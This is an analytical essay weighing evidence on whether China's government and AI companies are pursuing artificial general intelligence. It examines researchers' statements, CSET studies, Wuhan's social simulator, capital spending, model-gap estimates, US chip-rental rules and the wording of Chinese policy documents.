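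Yao had been just as relaxed in June. NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China's AGI Push* reported that he told a Tencent conference he wanted to establish a lasting AGI organisation in China. At the same event, he called AI a long game whose second half had only just begun. He said everyone was currently working on coding, but researchers were still exploring multimodal and embodied routes, according to 張 (2026), in *被問及騰訊AI慢了？ 姚順雨︰AI屬長期遊戲 下半場剛開始*. He also thought methods had matured and the harder task now was to find good problems to apply them to. This view is convenient for someone whose employer has a great many products, but he also said it was a big part of why he joined.

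Andrew Yao told new graduate students at Tsinghua in August that AI was already faster than people at incremental research, as OhmyNews reported. He thought people would be left with creating new concepts, and urged the students to remain AI's boss. Yao, a leading advocate of embodied AI, therefore also takes automated research seriously, at least as a problem for his students.

### AGI research as AI Plus work

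State laboratories have reason to describe their research in practical terms because the government wants practical results. Qian found that some of them interpret the AI Plus programme creatively to justify work aimed at AGI, particularly on agents and AI for science. The Shanghai institute's paper on its self-evolving system is one example. Academics at leading universities have also written reports on what AGI could do for manufacturing, scientific research and public data management.

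A laboratory could therefore describe a robot that learns from experience as help for factories when applying for AI Plus money, and as a step toward *tongyong rengong zhineng* when applying for money offered under that name, as in the Anhui contest. Official descriptions of research may hide or exaggerate an interest in AGI, depending on the funder.

Some scientists also have access to the leadership. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi Jinping. Zheng thinks of AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. Qian sees his lecture as the most direct example of these ideas reaching the leadership, and thinks some phrases in the new Five-Year Plan echo what scientists had been saying. But she calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", and the lecture doesn't show that the leadership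 shares Zheng's goals.

### What CSET found in the papers

Analysts at CSET, the Georgetown centre where Hannas and Chang work, tried to look beyond official descriptions by examining the research itself. They first used public sources to identify who in China was taking steps toward general AI. They rejected the term AGI as ambiguous, along with its usual link to human-level intelligence, and looked instead for work on broadly capable AI that can function on its own in new situations. They identified three relevant areas of research: machine learning, brain-inspired AI, and interfaces that connect brains to computers. They also built a database of people, institutions and projects, and a prototype "watchboard" to give warning of developments.

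A later CSET study looked for such research in Chinese scientific papers published in Chinese and English between 2018 and 2022. Most of the AI papers covered routine applications, but the analysts also found "a significant body of research" on what they called AGI precursor technologies. They concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI were "genuine and must be taken seriously". A broad range of researchers did this work, with the greatest concentration around Beijing. Foreign contributions supported it but were not its main driver.

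The result depends heavily on what counts as a precursor. Machine learning covers almost all of modern AI, so if the later study drew on the same three areas, a great many papers could qualify. For example, a hypothetical paper on a robot that learns to open unfamiliar kinds of door could count as a step toward general AI because it is about acting in new situations. The paper would look the same whether its author hoped to build AGI or just a better delivery robot.

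The conclusion also uses a lower standard for AGI than many readers will assume, because the later study describes China's aim as "broadly capable" AI, "also called" AGI. The evidence that Chinese scientists are working on broadly capable AI is convincing, since scientists almost everywhere are working on it. But it doesn't show that they expect to build AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

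Papers alone don't establish what the Chinese state intends. Scientists choose many of their own topics, and a state that funds research widely will fund some AGI work without having a plan for AGI. To show that the state prioritizes AGI, an analyst would need to know how the share of such work had changed and what the state had given up to fund it. A comparison with other countries would also help. If the same method found just as many precursors in British or Canadian papers, the count would show only that China has a large, normal AI research community.

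The finding that a broad range of people do this research also fits poorly with the idea of a race. A crash programme would probably gather the best people in a few places and stop them from publishing. Open papers by many groups look more like ordinary science, though a secret programme could exist alongside them. The papers end in 2022, so they can't show how Chinese research changed after ChatGPT.

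### The Wuhan experiment

In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) relied instead on evidence from institutions, official announcements and local news. They argue that Wuhan is a test bed for an embodied route to AGI that the authorities plan to extend across China. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform for the city's industry. In November 2022 Peking University set up an institute in the same zone, with Zhu Songchun as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator".

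Chen Shuo of BIGAI describes the simulator as a virtual society of millions of people, in which officials can test the long-term effects of a decision before making it. Zhu says it combines data about individuals, groups and public services, and can be used to give early warning of problems and monitor the movement of the population. Hannas and colleagues see a second purpose, which is for the AI to learn from the city as it helps to run it, and so develop toward AGI while following values set by the Communist Party. Their paper shows that Zhu wants this and has found a city to try it in.

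The evidence that the state wants AGI from the simulator is weaker. City officials have reason to pay for better traffic management and closer surveillance even if they have never thought about AGI. Hannas and colleagues cite a funding guide for AGI research, issued by the National Natural Science Foundation of China in January 2025, as confirmation that the state backs the simulator. The guide does show that a national agency funds AGI research under that name. But the passage they quote calls for realistic simulated environments in which AI agents can interact, and does not mention Wuhan.

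Some of their translations also make the project sound more ambitious than it may be. They render 自主可控通用人工智能 as "autonomously controllable AGI". In Chinese policy writing, 自主可控 usually describes technology that China controls without depending on foreign suppliers. The phrase could therefore mean little more than home-grown general-purpose AI, which would suit a platform built with Huawei. They also quote a local institute's motto, "based in Wuhan, radiating to Hubei, and serving the whole country", as a sign that China intends to roll out AGI from Wuhan, but the motto doesn't mention AGI, and many provincial institutions could use one like it.

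Wuhan's main AI computing centre grew from 100 petaflops in 2021 to 400 in September 2024, when it was serving about 300 companies. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. If the centre counts at half precision, as Chinese centres usually do, its 2024 capacity roughly equals that of 400 Nvidia H100 chips. The city as a whole expected to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, or about 30,000 such chips by the same conversion. Hannas and colleagues call this the highest concentration in any Chinese city, but it is spread across several centres with many other users, and the AGI project gets only part of it.

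Huawei's role is another reason for doubt. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that China focuses on using AI to solve practical development problems, while the United States pursues AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence.

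## What do companies' products and spending show?

*China is running multiple AI races*, a 2026 Brookings commentary, makes a more careful version of Ren's contrast and supports it with products. According to the commentary, American technology companies are pouring money into data centres in the hope of reaching AGI, while Chinese companies are competing on efficiency, adoption and "physical integration", which means building AI into phones, cars and robots. It allows for exceptions, including Liang Wenfeng and Eddie Wu. It argues that Chinese companies differ because they can't match American ones in chips or money and because Beijing steers them toward putting AI to use.

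A company aiming at AGI might also sell these products. A product is evidence against that aim only if companies with the aim are less likely than other companies to make it.

### Efficient models and free models

Chinese laboratories have become very good at getting more out of each chip. A mixture-of-experts model runs only the parts it needs for each piece of text. Sparse attention compares each word with a selection of the others instead of all of them, and Brookings says it helped DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly match GPT-5 on complex reasoning. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely, so the model needs fewer chips to run. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte at eight bits per number and half that at four. Moonshot has trained a model to work at four bits from the start.

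A company with few chips would do all this whether it wanted to sell cheap chatbots or train the largest model it could. H, the engineer Afra Wang interviewed, saw DeepSeek's sparse models as a sign of Liang's belief in AGI, while Brookings treats the same technique as part of a race for efficiency. To choose between these interpretations, one would need to know how DeepSeek uses the computing time it saves.

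Open weights look more promising as evidence. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and early in 2026 developers were uploading more new models based on Chinese ones than on American ones. Airbnb's chief executive has said his company's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Download counts can exaggerate popularity, since a program that fetches the same model whenever a server starts may add to the total each time, but building a new model on top of an old one takes some work.

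The companies give away their models and charge for computing, integration and support. The models they give away are months behind the best American ones, so a laboratory loses little by releasing them, even if the technology creates the world's largest industry, as Wu thinks it will. The laboratory gains users, a reputation and, as Liang told his investors, a more settled staff.

A better test is whether a company releases the weights of a model it could profit from keeping closed. Alibaba sells its newest flagship, Qwen 4, only as a service and keeps the weights closed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. It is probably protecting its cloud sales. Moonshot, whose founder called AGI the only meaningful thing to do this decade, still publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model. In this comparison of only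 two companies, the one whose founder is more focused on AGI is also more open.

### Phones, assistants and robots

ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a handset whose Doubao assistant can operate apps by itself. Huawei is working with app developers so that their agents can interact with Huawei's. Alibaba is connecting its consumer services to the Qwen app so that customers can shop or order food by asking. These assistants have had trouble getting access to other companies' apps, notably WeChat.

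Of the products on Brookings' list, assistants inside shopping and messaging apps are the best evidence for its view. Their value comes mostly from what the company already has, such as customers' contacts, past orders and payment details. Yao Shunyu made the same argument about WeChat. A company that can win customers this way has less need to be first to AGI, but it might still try. Google is adding similar features to Android phones while its DeepMind lab pursues AGI.

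Robots are more ambiguous evidence. Brookings presents Unitree's humanoids as part of a different race from the one to AGI, but many of the scientists Qian studied think robots are the way to AGI. Robotaxis and voice assistants in cars are even weaker evidence. Baidu runs one of the largest robotaxi services, and its chief executive, Robin Li, says nobody knows how to reach AGI. Carmakers such as Nio and BYD would want voice assistants whatever anyone believed about AGI.

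Coding agents are missing from the list, although several Chinese laboratories treat them as central. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that no one used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, but they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year. On this product, at least, Chinese and American companies are competing directly. A laboratory would build a coding agent whether it hoped to automate AI research or to win Anthropic's customers.

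### What the big companies spend

In early 2025 Alibaba promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than its total capital spending in the previous ten years. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate put this at $17.5 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Amazon alone spent in 2024.

Alibaba has since increased its spending. By May 2026, *字節跳動AI投資大加碼 今年資本支出將達9,300億元*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, put the plan at 380 to 480 billion yuan, with 70% of the chip money going to Chinese chips. Alibaba spent 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026. It spent 50.5 billion in the September quarter, 60% more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. *Alibaba-Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors, puts the previous quarter at 67.7 billion. If that figure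 is right, Alibaba spent almost as much in those six months as in the whole year to March.

Alibaba can't fund this spending from its current income. Its free cash flow for the quarter was minus 34.5 billion yuan, and in August it launched a $10 billion share sale to pay for computing. Management expects spending to peak in 2027 and 2028. Investors seem unimpressed, since the shares have lost about 40% of their value this year.

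Alibaba clearly puts AI infrastructure ahead of short-term profit. It is less clear that it prioritises AGI, because cloud revenue grew by 53% in the same quarter and customers would have used much of the new capacity. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings* quotes the finance chief, Toby Xu, promising "disciplined investments in AI capabilities with a focus on return on invested capital". Finance chiefs say such things to reassure shareholders, but the promise doesn't suggest a race. The division that develops Qwen lost 10.5 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion) in the quarter. That loss is probably a better guide than the data-centre budget to how much money Alibaba is willing to lose on its models, though it also includes the cost of ordinary products.

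ByteDance is spending more aggressively. Its first budget for 2026 was 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion), about half of it for advanced chips, according to Tech Digest's *TikTok parent company targets $23 billion AI spend* (2026). In May, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported an increase of at least a quarter, with a larger share for Chinese chips. Some of the extra money went to higher memory prices. The same month, Bloomberg reported that the company was discussing spending as much as $70 billion in 2026 and about $100 billion in 2027. The Straits Times carried the article as *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion*, with the headline figure in Singapore dollars.

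These reports are hard to reconcile. Bloomberg's sources put ByteDance's 2025 spending at about $25 billion, which would make the original 2026 budget a small cut, but Tech Digest called it a significant increase. The reports may have counted different things. Bloomberg's sources also said that the $70 billion was preliminary and could change every quarter.

ByteDance's finances suggest that the increase was real. Its profit for the first half of 2026 fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion, even though revenue rose by about 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. In September it was arranging a $29.6 billion loan, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). Because it is private, it can accept lower profits without its share price falling. It also has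 obvious uses for the chips in Doubao, which has more than 300 million monthly users, and in TikTok's AI recommendations.

The other two large cloud companies are more cautious. Analysts expected Tencent to spend 90 to 100 billion yuan in 2026 and Baidu about 40 billion.

### How this compares with the United States

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to a combined $725 billion in 2026. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together planned to spend roughly $70 billion to $130 billion, depending mainly on which report about ByteDance is right. The American total is between five and eleven times as large. A forecast by the research firm TrendForce, which UDN also reports, suggests the ratio is nearer the higher figure. It put the 2026 spending of nine cloud companies at about $830 billion. Subtracting the four American companies' $725 billion leaves only about $105 billion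 for Oracle and the four Chinese companies together.

Ke Yan, an analyst in Singapore, told Bloomberg that the gap is narrower than it looks because construction costs less in China, and that the gap "in raw ambition is narrower still". He is right about construction costs, but Chinese companies have to spend much of the money on weaker chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2,000 trillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50,000 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware. A data centre of Huawei chips would have to cost far less than one of Nvidia chips to make up for that difference.

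Neither total measures spending on AGI. American companies also use their data centres to run online shops, office software and advertising, so the gap in AGI spending could be larger or smaller than the gap in capital spending.

Chinese start-ups have closed some of the funding gap with American ones. At the time of ChinaTalk's debate, Alibaba and Tencent had invested $341 million in Zhipu, while Microsoft had invested $14 billion in OpenAI, and no major Chinese start-up except perhaps DeepSeek was worth more than $3.3 billion. In 2026 DeepSeek and Zhipu each raised more than $3.3 billion in a single round. But Stanford HAI found that private investment in American AI in 2025 was more than 20 times China's disclosed total, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. It warned that this probably understates Chinese spending because much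 of the money comes through the state.

### Staff and pay

Qian reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and that researchers at Chinese laboratories earn roughly an eighth as much as those at American laboratories. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

DeepSeek's small size could reflect a shortage of chips. Researchers can contribute little without computing time to test their ideas, so a laboratory with few chips has little reason to hire hundreds more people. The small size also fits what Liang says about restraint.

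The pay gap is harder to explain by a shortage of chips. Wages in China are generally lower, and researchers there have fewer rich employers to choose from. But ByteDance made about $50 billion in profit in 2025 and could afford American salaries. If its managers thought AGI was two years away and that whoever got there first would take everything, they would probably be offering much more to the people who could build it.

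### How far behind are the models?

In 2026, journalists and institutes reported the gap between the best American and Chinese models either as a percentage, as low as about 3%, or as a length of time, up to nine months. The percentages usually compare leaderboard scores. According to Stanford HAI, Anthropic's best model led its closest Chinese competitor by 2.7% in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a new low of about 3% in October.

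The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. In early 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models on it by an average of eight points, according to Epoch AI. That gap is about 5% of GPT-5.2 Pro's score of about 152, or about four months of progress. The delay is easier to interpret than the percentage, which means little because the index has no natural zero.

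The lag in months is also awkward to measure, because it depends on which American model one counts from. Suppose American laboratories released a model that scored 48 in January and one that scored 53 in May, and a Chinese laboratory released one that scored 50 in July. The Chinese model is six months behind the first American model and two months behind the second. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's scores and compare the lines.

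Two government institutes disagree about how far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro is, probably in part because their methods and test questions differ. In May the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the model about eight months behind and said the gap was widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The Decoder suspected the agency of a political agenda and pointed to independent figures showing a steady gap. The UK's AI Security Institute put V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Its estimate of the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

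Rankings also depend on the date. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. In late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so part of that gap comes from the change in tests. Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and Tom's Hardware said the gap could be as long as nine months. The average gap in Epoch AI's data since 2023 is seven months, with a range of four to 14.

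A reasonable estimate is that Chinese models were six to nine months behind the best American models in late 2026, and the gap was probably growing. Benchmark scores may overstate some models' abilities, since many laboratories buy training data for the tests on which they are behind. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard practice across the industry, and suggests that GLM-5.3 is narrower than the best American models.

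The size of the gap is weak evidence of intent, because Chinese laboratories may have kept it small partly by distillation. Anthropic says it linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. If Anthropic is right, distillation would suit a company that wanted to sell a model nearly as good as Claude for less. Reaching AGI first would eventually require another method, because copying a leader's answers is unlikely to take a company past the leader.

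### Too few chips or too little belief?

The Skeptic and the Believer disagreed about why China had no clusters of 100,000 AI chips in early 2025. The Skeptic blamed a lack of belief in AGI, while the Believer blamed a lack of good chips.

| Evidence | If belief is lacking | If chips are lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | Clusters stay small even at companies with money and suitable chips | Companies build large clusters wherever they can get suitable chips |
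| Computing used for training | A low share, even when chips are plentiful | A low share that rises with supply |
| Renting abroad | Little, mostly to serve foreign users | A lot, including for training, and delays if it stops |
| Complaints about chips | Few | Many, from people who run training |

**Cluster size.** Nobody appears to have shown publicly that a Chinese company has trained a model on a single cluster of 100,000 advanced chips. Zhipu now runs a model on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, but it uses them to answer customers' requests.

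Training demands more of the hardware than serving customers does. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, and a fault in one can hold up the rest. A chip that handles customers' requests can fail without stopping the others. In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, with encouragement from officials, and delayed the release when the attempt failed, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). The Skeptic's estimate of a million new chips in 2024 doesn't separate those that could sustain a training run from those that couldn't, which weakens the argument considerably.

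Commercial rivalry may also keep Chinese companies from sharing chips, however strongly they believe in AGI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. The Chinese developers watch one another closely. Before the Chinese New Year in February 2026, nearly every leading laboratory except DeepSeek rushed out a flagship model, partly because of rumours that DeepSeek was about to release V4, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*.

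**Share used for training.** Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, of how OpenAI and Anthropic together divide their computing. The share for pre-training, which gives a model its general abilities, falls from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training, which improves it at particular tasks, rises from 5% to 55%. These American companies would therefore still be using about three-fifths of their computing to make better models in late 2026.

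No one has published a comparable estimate for China. The best available evidence is Lin Junyang's remark at AGI-Next that his team at Alibaba used most of its chips to meet delivery commitments. Both sides can cite it. The Believer would blame the chip shortage, but Alibaba still chose to serve customers first. A company that prioritized AGI would have made more customers wait, though it would also have lost some of the income that pays for research.

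The American figures also make cluster size a weaker test of whether a company believes in AGI. In much of post-training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and a company can probably spread those attempts over several sites more easily than it can split a pre-training run. A laboratory that believed in AGI might therefore have less need for a single giant cluster in 2026 than in 2024.

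Chinese companies rent a lot of computing power overseas. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. ByteDance is also planning a $25 billion project in Thailand, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*.

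Demand from Chinese companies was so strong that in November 2026 Nvidia told data-centre operators to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. This is hard to explain on the Skeptic's view, because Chinese companies would probably not pay for computing power in Malaysia if the chips standing idle at home were good enough. However, some of this capacity serves TikTok, and a company could rent chips for advertising or video without any interest in AGI.

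Lin, Liang and Tang Jie have all said that their companies are short of computing power or falling behind, and each had something to gain from saying so. Zhipu, however, announced in July 2025 that it had enough computing power and didn't plan to buy more chips, according to Forbes Ukraine's *Китайські стартапи здешевлюють ШІ* (2025). But Zhipu had reason to play down any shortage, because the United States had recently put it on a sanctions list and it was advertising a model that needed only eight Nvidia H20 chips.

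### What happened when the US restricted rentals

A new American rule soon gave outsiders a better test. Since 19 November 2026, operators have needed a licence for certain advanced American chips in any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese company remote access to more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to linked data centres that share work, which stops a company from getting around it by renting many small pieces. Operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission.

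Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers foreign suppliers, a person familiar with its operations told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). It has released a major model about every six months, but it expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, because capacity in China couldn't make up the difference. Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and it has been looking for computing power in Europe.

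Zhipu's GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, was due in November. One source said the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But better defences against distillation had already delayed it, so the rule can't explain the whole delay. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of the size, and said a new design let it match models of two to three trillion parameters.

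Kyle Chan of Brookings said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that defences against distillation slow post-training, and therefore the smaller updates between flagship models, while losing remote computing does more harm to the big pre-training runs. Paul Triolo, a consultant, said in the same article that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other developers, which train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips.

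These forecasts come from people who spoke within weeks of the rule, most of them anonymously, and the delays may turn out shorter. They still support one of the Believer's important points, that a lack of suitable chips limits training at Moonshot and perhaps at Alibaba. According to Tom's Hardware, the rule seems to have left data centres in Asia with spare capacity, which suggests that the barrier there is legal and that Chinese customers would have used the chips.

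The same evidence doesn't show why companies want the chips. Moonshot's founder says he wants AGI, and the company uses rented chips to train flagship models, so a chip shortage is a good explanation for its limits. A shortage explains less at ByteDance, which has much more money and many more ways to spend it.

The shortage may make these companies' priorities easier to see in 2027. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" because it will show whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, companies will have to divide a scarce supply between researchers and customers. It would considerably weaken the Skeptic's case if ByteDance gave most of its best chips to a single training run and let Doubao's users wait.

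## What do government documents and leaders' speeches say about AGI?

China's central authorities have used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, usually translated as "artificial general intelligence", in at least three important texts: the State Council's 2017 AI plan, the summary of an April 2023 Politburo meeting, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. The passages that analysts on both sides of the debate quote contain no date for reaching AGI and no call to reach it before the United States. But the wording has become harder to read as a reference to chatbots, and in November 2026 the party's theory journal warned that AI might one day threaten human survival.

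### How much weight each text carries

An analyst who gives a provincial contest notice the same weight as a Politburo decision can find support for almost any view of Chinese intentions. The most authoritative documents are the Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature adopts, and those issued by the party's Central Committee and the State Council. Ministries and provinces must turn these into their own programmes. Many agencies bargain over the wording, so a phrase rarely appears by accident, but it may be there only because one ministry or group of scientists wanted it.

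Politburo meetings and Xi Jinping's speeches carry as much political weight but are vaguer. The public usually sees only a summary of them from Xinhua, the official news agency. At a Politburo "study session", an expert gives a lecture and then Xi speaks. Officials throughout the country treat Xi's remarks as guidance, but the lecture is one expert's opinion.

A ministry's document matters mainly to the industries it supervises, and a local plan to one city or province. The party press ranks below all of these as a source of policy, but it often explains what a higher text meant. The weight of an article in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, depends partly on who wrote it. On 16 October 2026 the journal published a proposal by Liu Yunjie, an engineer, for a "high-speed rail" network linking China's computing centres. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing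 Power* recommends the article to foreign readers partly because of the journal's political significance. But Liu is chief scientist of a laboratory that studies advanced networks, so he was also arguing for his own field. The journal's website publishes quicker commentaries, which carry less weight than articles in the journal.

Writers in the party press usually show where they stand by quoting senior leaders. When *Qiushi* discussed the global governance of AI in November, it cited a July speech by Xi and called his remarks 根本遵循, a "fundamental guide".

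The table shows whether the passages that analysts quote from the main disputed texts contain the Chinese term for AGI.

| Text | What the quoted passages say | 通用人工智能? |
|---|---|---|
| State Council AI plan, 2017 | Develop its "mathematical models and theory" | Yes |
| Politburo study session, October 2018 | Explore the "uncharted zones" of AI | No |
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | Attach importance to its development | Yes |
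| Beijing city measures, May 2023 | Explore "new paths" toward it | Yes |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Gain an early advantage in AI | No |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | Plan general and industry-specific large models | No |
| AI Plus opinions, August 2025 | Spread models and agents through the economy | No |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Explore pathways toward its development | Yes |

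### The 2017 plan and Xi's "uncharted zones"

The State Council's 2017 plan includes 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The Jamestown Foundation treats this as the start of a national pursuit of AGI. It also cites the plan's call for AI with 强泛化能力, "strong generalization capabilities". That phrase is weaker evidence, because in machine learning a system generalises when it works on data it did not see in training, and a narrow system such as a face-recognition camera can do that.

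Qian thinks the 2017 term can safely be read as general-purpose AI, but the reference to mathematical theory makes this less certain. General-purpose chatbots hardly existed in 2017, so the scientists who supplied such a phrase may well have meant the research field that Goertzel and Wang had named. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* supports that possibility. It looked for steps toward general AI at about 30 organisations in three fields, all named in the plan, and concluded that China saw their work as moving in that direction. Even so, a topic in a long research plan is a modest commitment. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that Beijing's practical priorities in those years were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation.

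In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo that scientists should "bravely venture into" (勇闯) the "uncharted zones" (无人区) of AI. He called AI an important means of gaining the initiative in global competition over science and technology. Jamestown admits that Xi did not use the term AGI but argues that his programme "presupposed AGI ambitions". His remarks are good evidence that he wanted China to lead in AI through original research as well as by applying other people's discoveries, but he could have wanted this without expecting human-level machines.

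### What the Politburo meant in 2023

The Politburo's April 2023 summary included the phrase 重视通用人工智能发展, which means attaching importance to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. ChinaTalk's Skeptic says this was the first time the top leaders had used the term. The Believer argues that everyone was talking about AGI that spring, so the leaders must at least have discussed human-level AI. The Skeptic answers that the leaders met a few months after ChatGPT became famous and may have been thinking mostly of language models.

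The Skeptic's best evidence is a *People's Daily* article, published a couple of months later, that explained the term as the opposite of specialised AI. Its author referred directly to the meeting and wrote that general-purpose AI was still in its "early stages". Party newspapers often clarify the leadership's decisions in this way, so the article deserves more weight than an ordinary column. It isn't conclusive, though, because researchers who believe in human-level AI also contrast it with specialised systems when they introduce the idea, and they too would have said in 2023 that it was at an early stage.

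In February 2025 the same newspaper published an article closer to the Believer's view. Gao Wen, who heads Pengcheng Lab and had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote that the world was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI". "Strong AI" usually means AI with human-like general abilities. Gao also called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". His article is evidence that an adviser with access to Xi believed AI was moving toward human-level ability and connected it with rivalry between states. But Gao was giving a scientist's assessment, whereas the 2023 author was explaining a Politburo decision.

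The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) seems to have interpreted the Politburo's phrase modestly, treating AGI as one promising technology among several. It made AGI one focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The data centres it described, with only 1,024 processors each, would have been tiny by American standards.

### Beijing's measures and other local plans

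Beijing's city government soon followed the Politburo. In May 2023 it issued "Several Measures for Promoting the Innovation and Development of General Artificial Intelligence", which uses the disputed term in its title. The city promised to pool computing power from several cloud providers, create open training datasets, and fund research on the algorithms behind large models. It also wanted to use general AI in city administration, medicine, finance and self-driving cars.

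ChinaTalk's Skeptic thinks this list of uses shows the real purpose of such plans. The Jamestown Foundation stresses a different passage, in which the city promised 探索通用人工智能新路径, "exploring new paths toward AGI", through embodied and brain-inspired systems. This is hard to read as a plan for more chatbots, since companies already knew how to build those. The city was also supporting Zhu Songchun's institute, BIGAI, which it helped establish in 2020 to develop "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities. Beijing therefore seems to have used the term in both senses, and to have seen AGI research as compatible with better hospitals and traffic control.

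Other regions' initiatives had less to do with AGI in the strong sense. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia opened a centre for combining general AI with industry and held a "Tongzhi Cup" contest for applications of the technology in the city of Ulanqab. More than 120 companies took part. Guangdong announced its own general AI initiative, and Anhui had a three-year action plan and a national contest that attracted over 300 teams. A company could enter contests like these with a customer-service program built on someone else's model.

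Shanghai's notice of April 2025 was more ambitious. It divided the subject into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence, which looks more like a research agenda than a list of products. Jamestown interprets the notice and Xi's Politburo speech that month as signs that the party now saw AGI breakthroughs as within reach. The timing is weak evidence, because a city agency might have planned its research programme long before it knew what Xi would say.

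### Xi's speech of April 2025

DeepSeek's success made the Politburo's next study session on AI, in April 2025, more urgent than the one in 2018. Xi told the members to 占领先机、赢得优势. Jamestown translates this as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", but nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "decisive". 先机 is closer to an early opening or a head start. The same article later translates the phrase more mildly as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". The difference matters because "decisive opportunity" suggests a single prize that one side will win for good, which is the idea behind an AGI race. A country can also seek an early advantage in electric cars or solar panels.

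Xi also asked for progress in basic theory and for AI software and hardware that China could control itself. Jamestown calls the speech "a tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon". It argues that the party's phrase for a "new generation" of AI, which Xi used, has included generalisable intelligence since the 2017 plan. But by that reasoning, any speech that used the phrase would be about AGI, even one about AI in coal mines. According to Jamestown's footnote, Xi also called for closer links between AI research and industry, led by companies, and for the upgrading of traditional industries.

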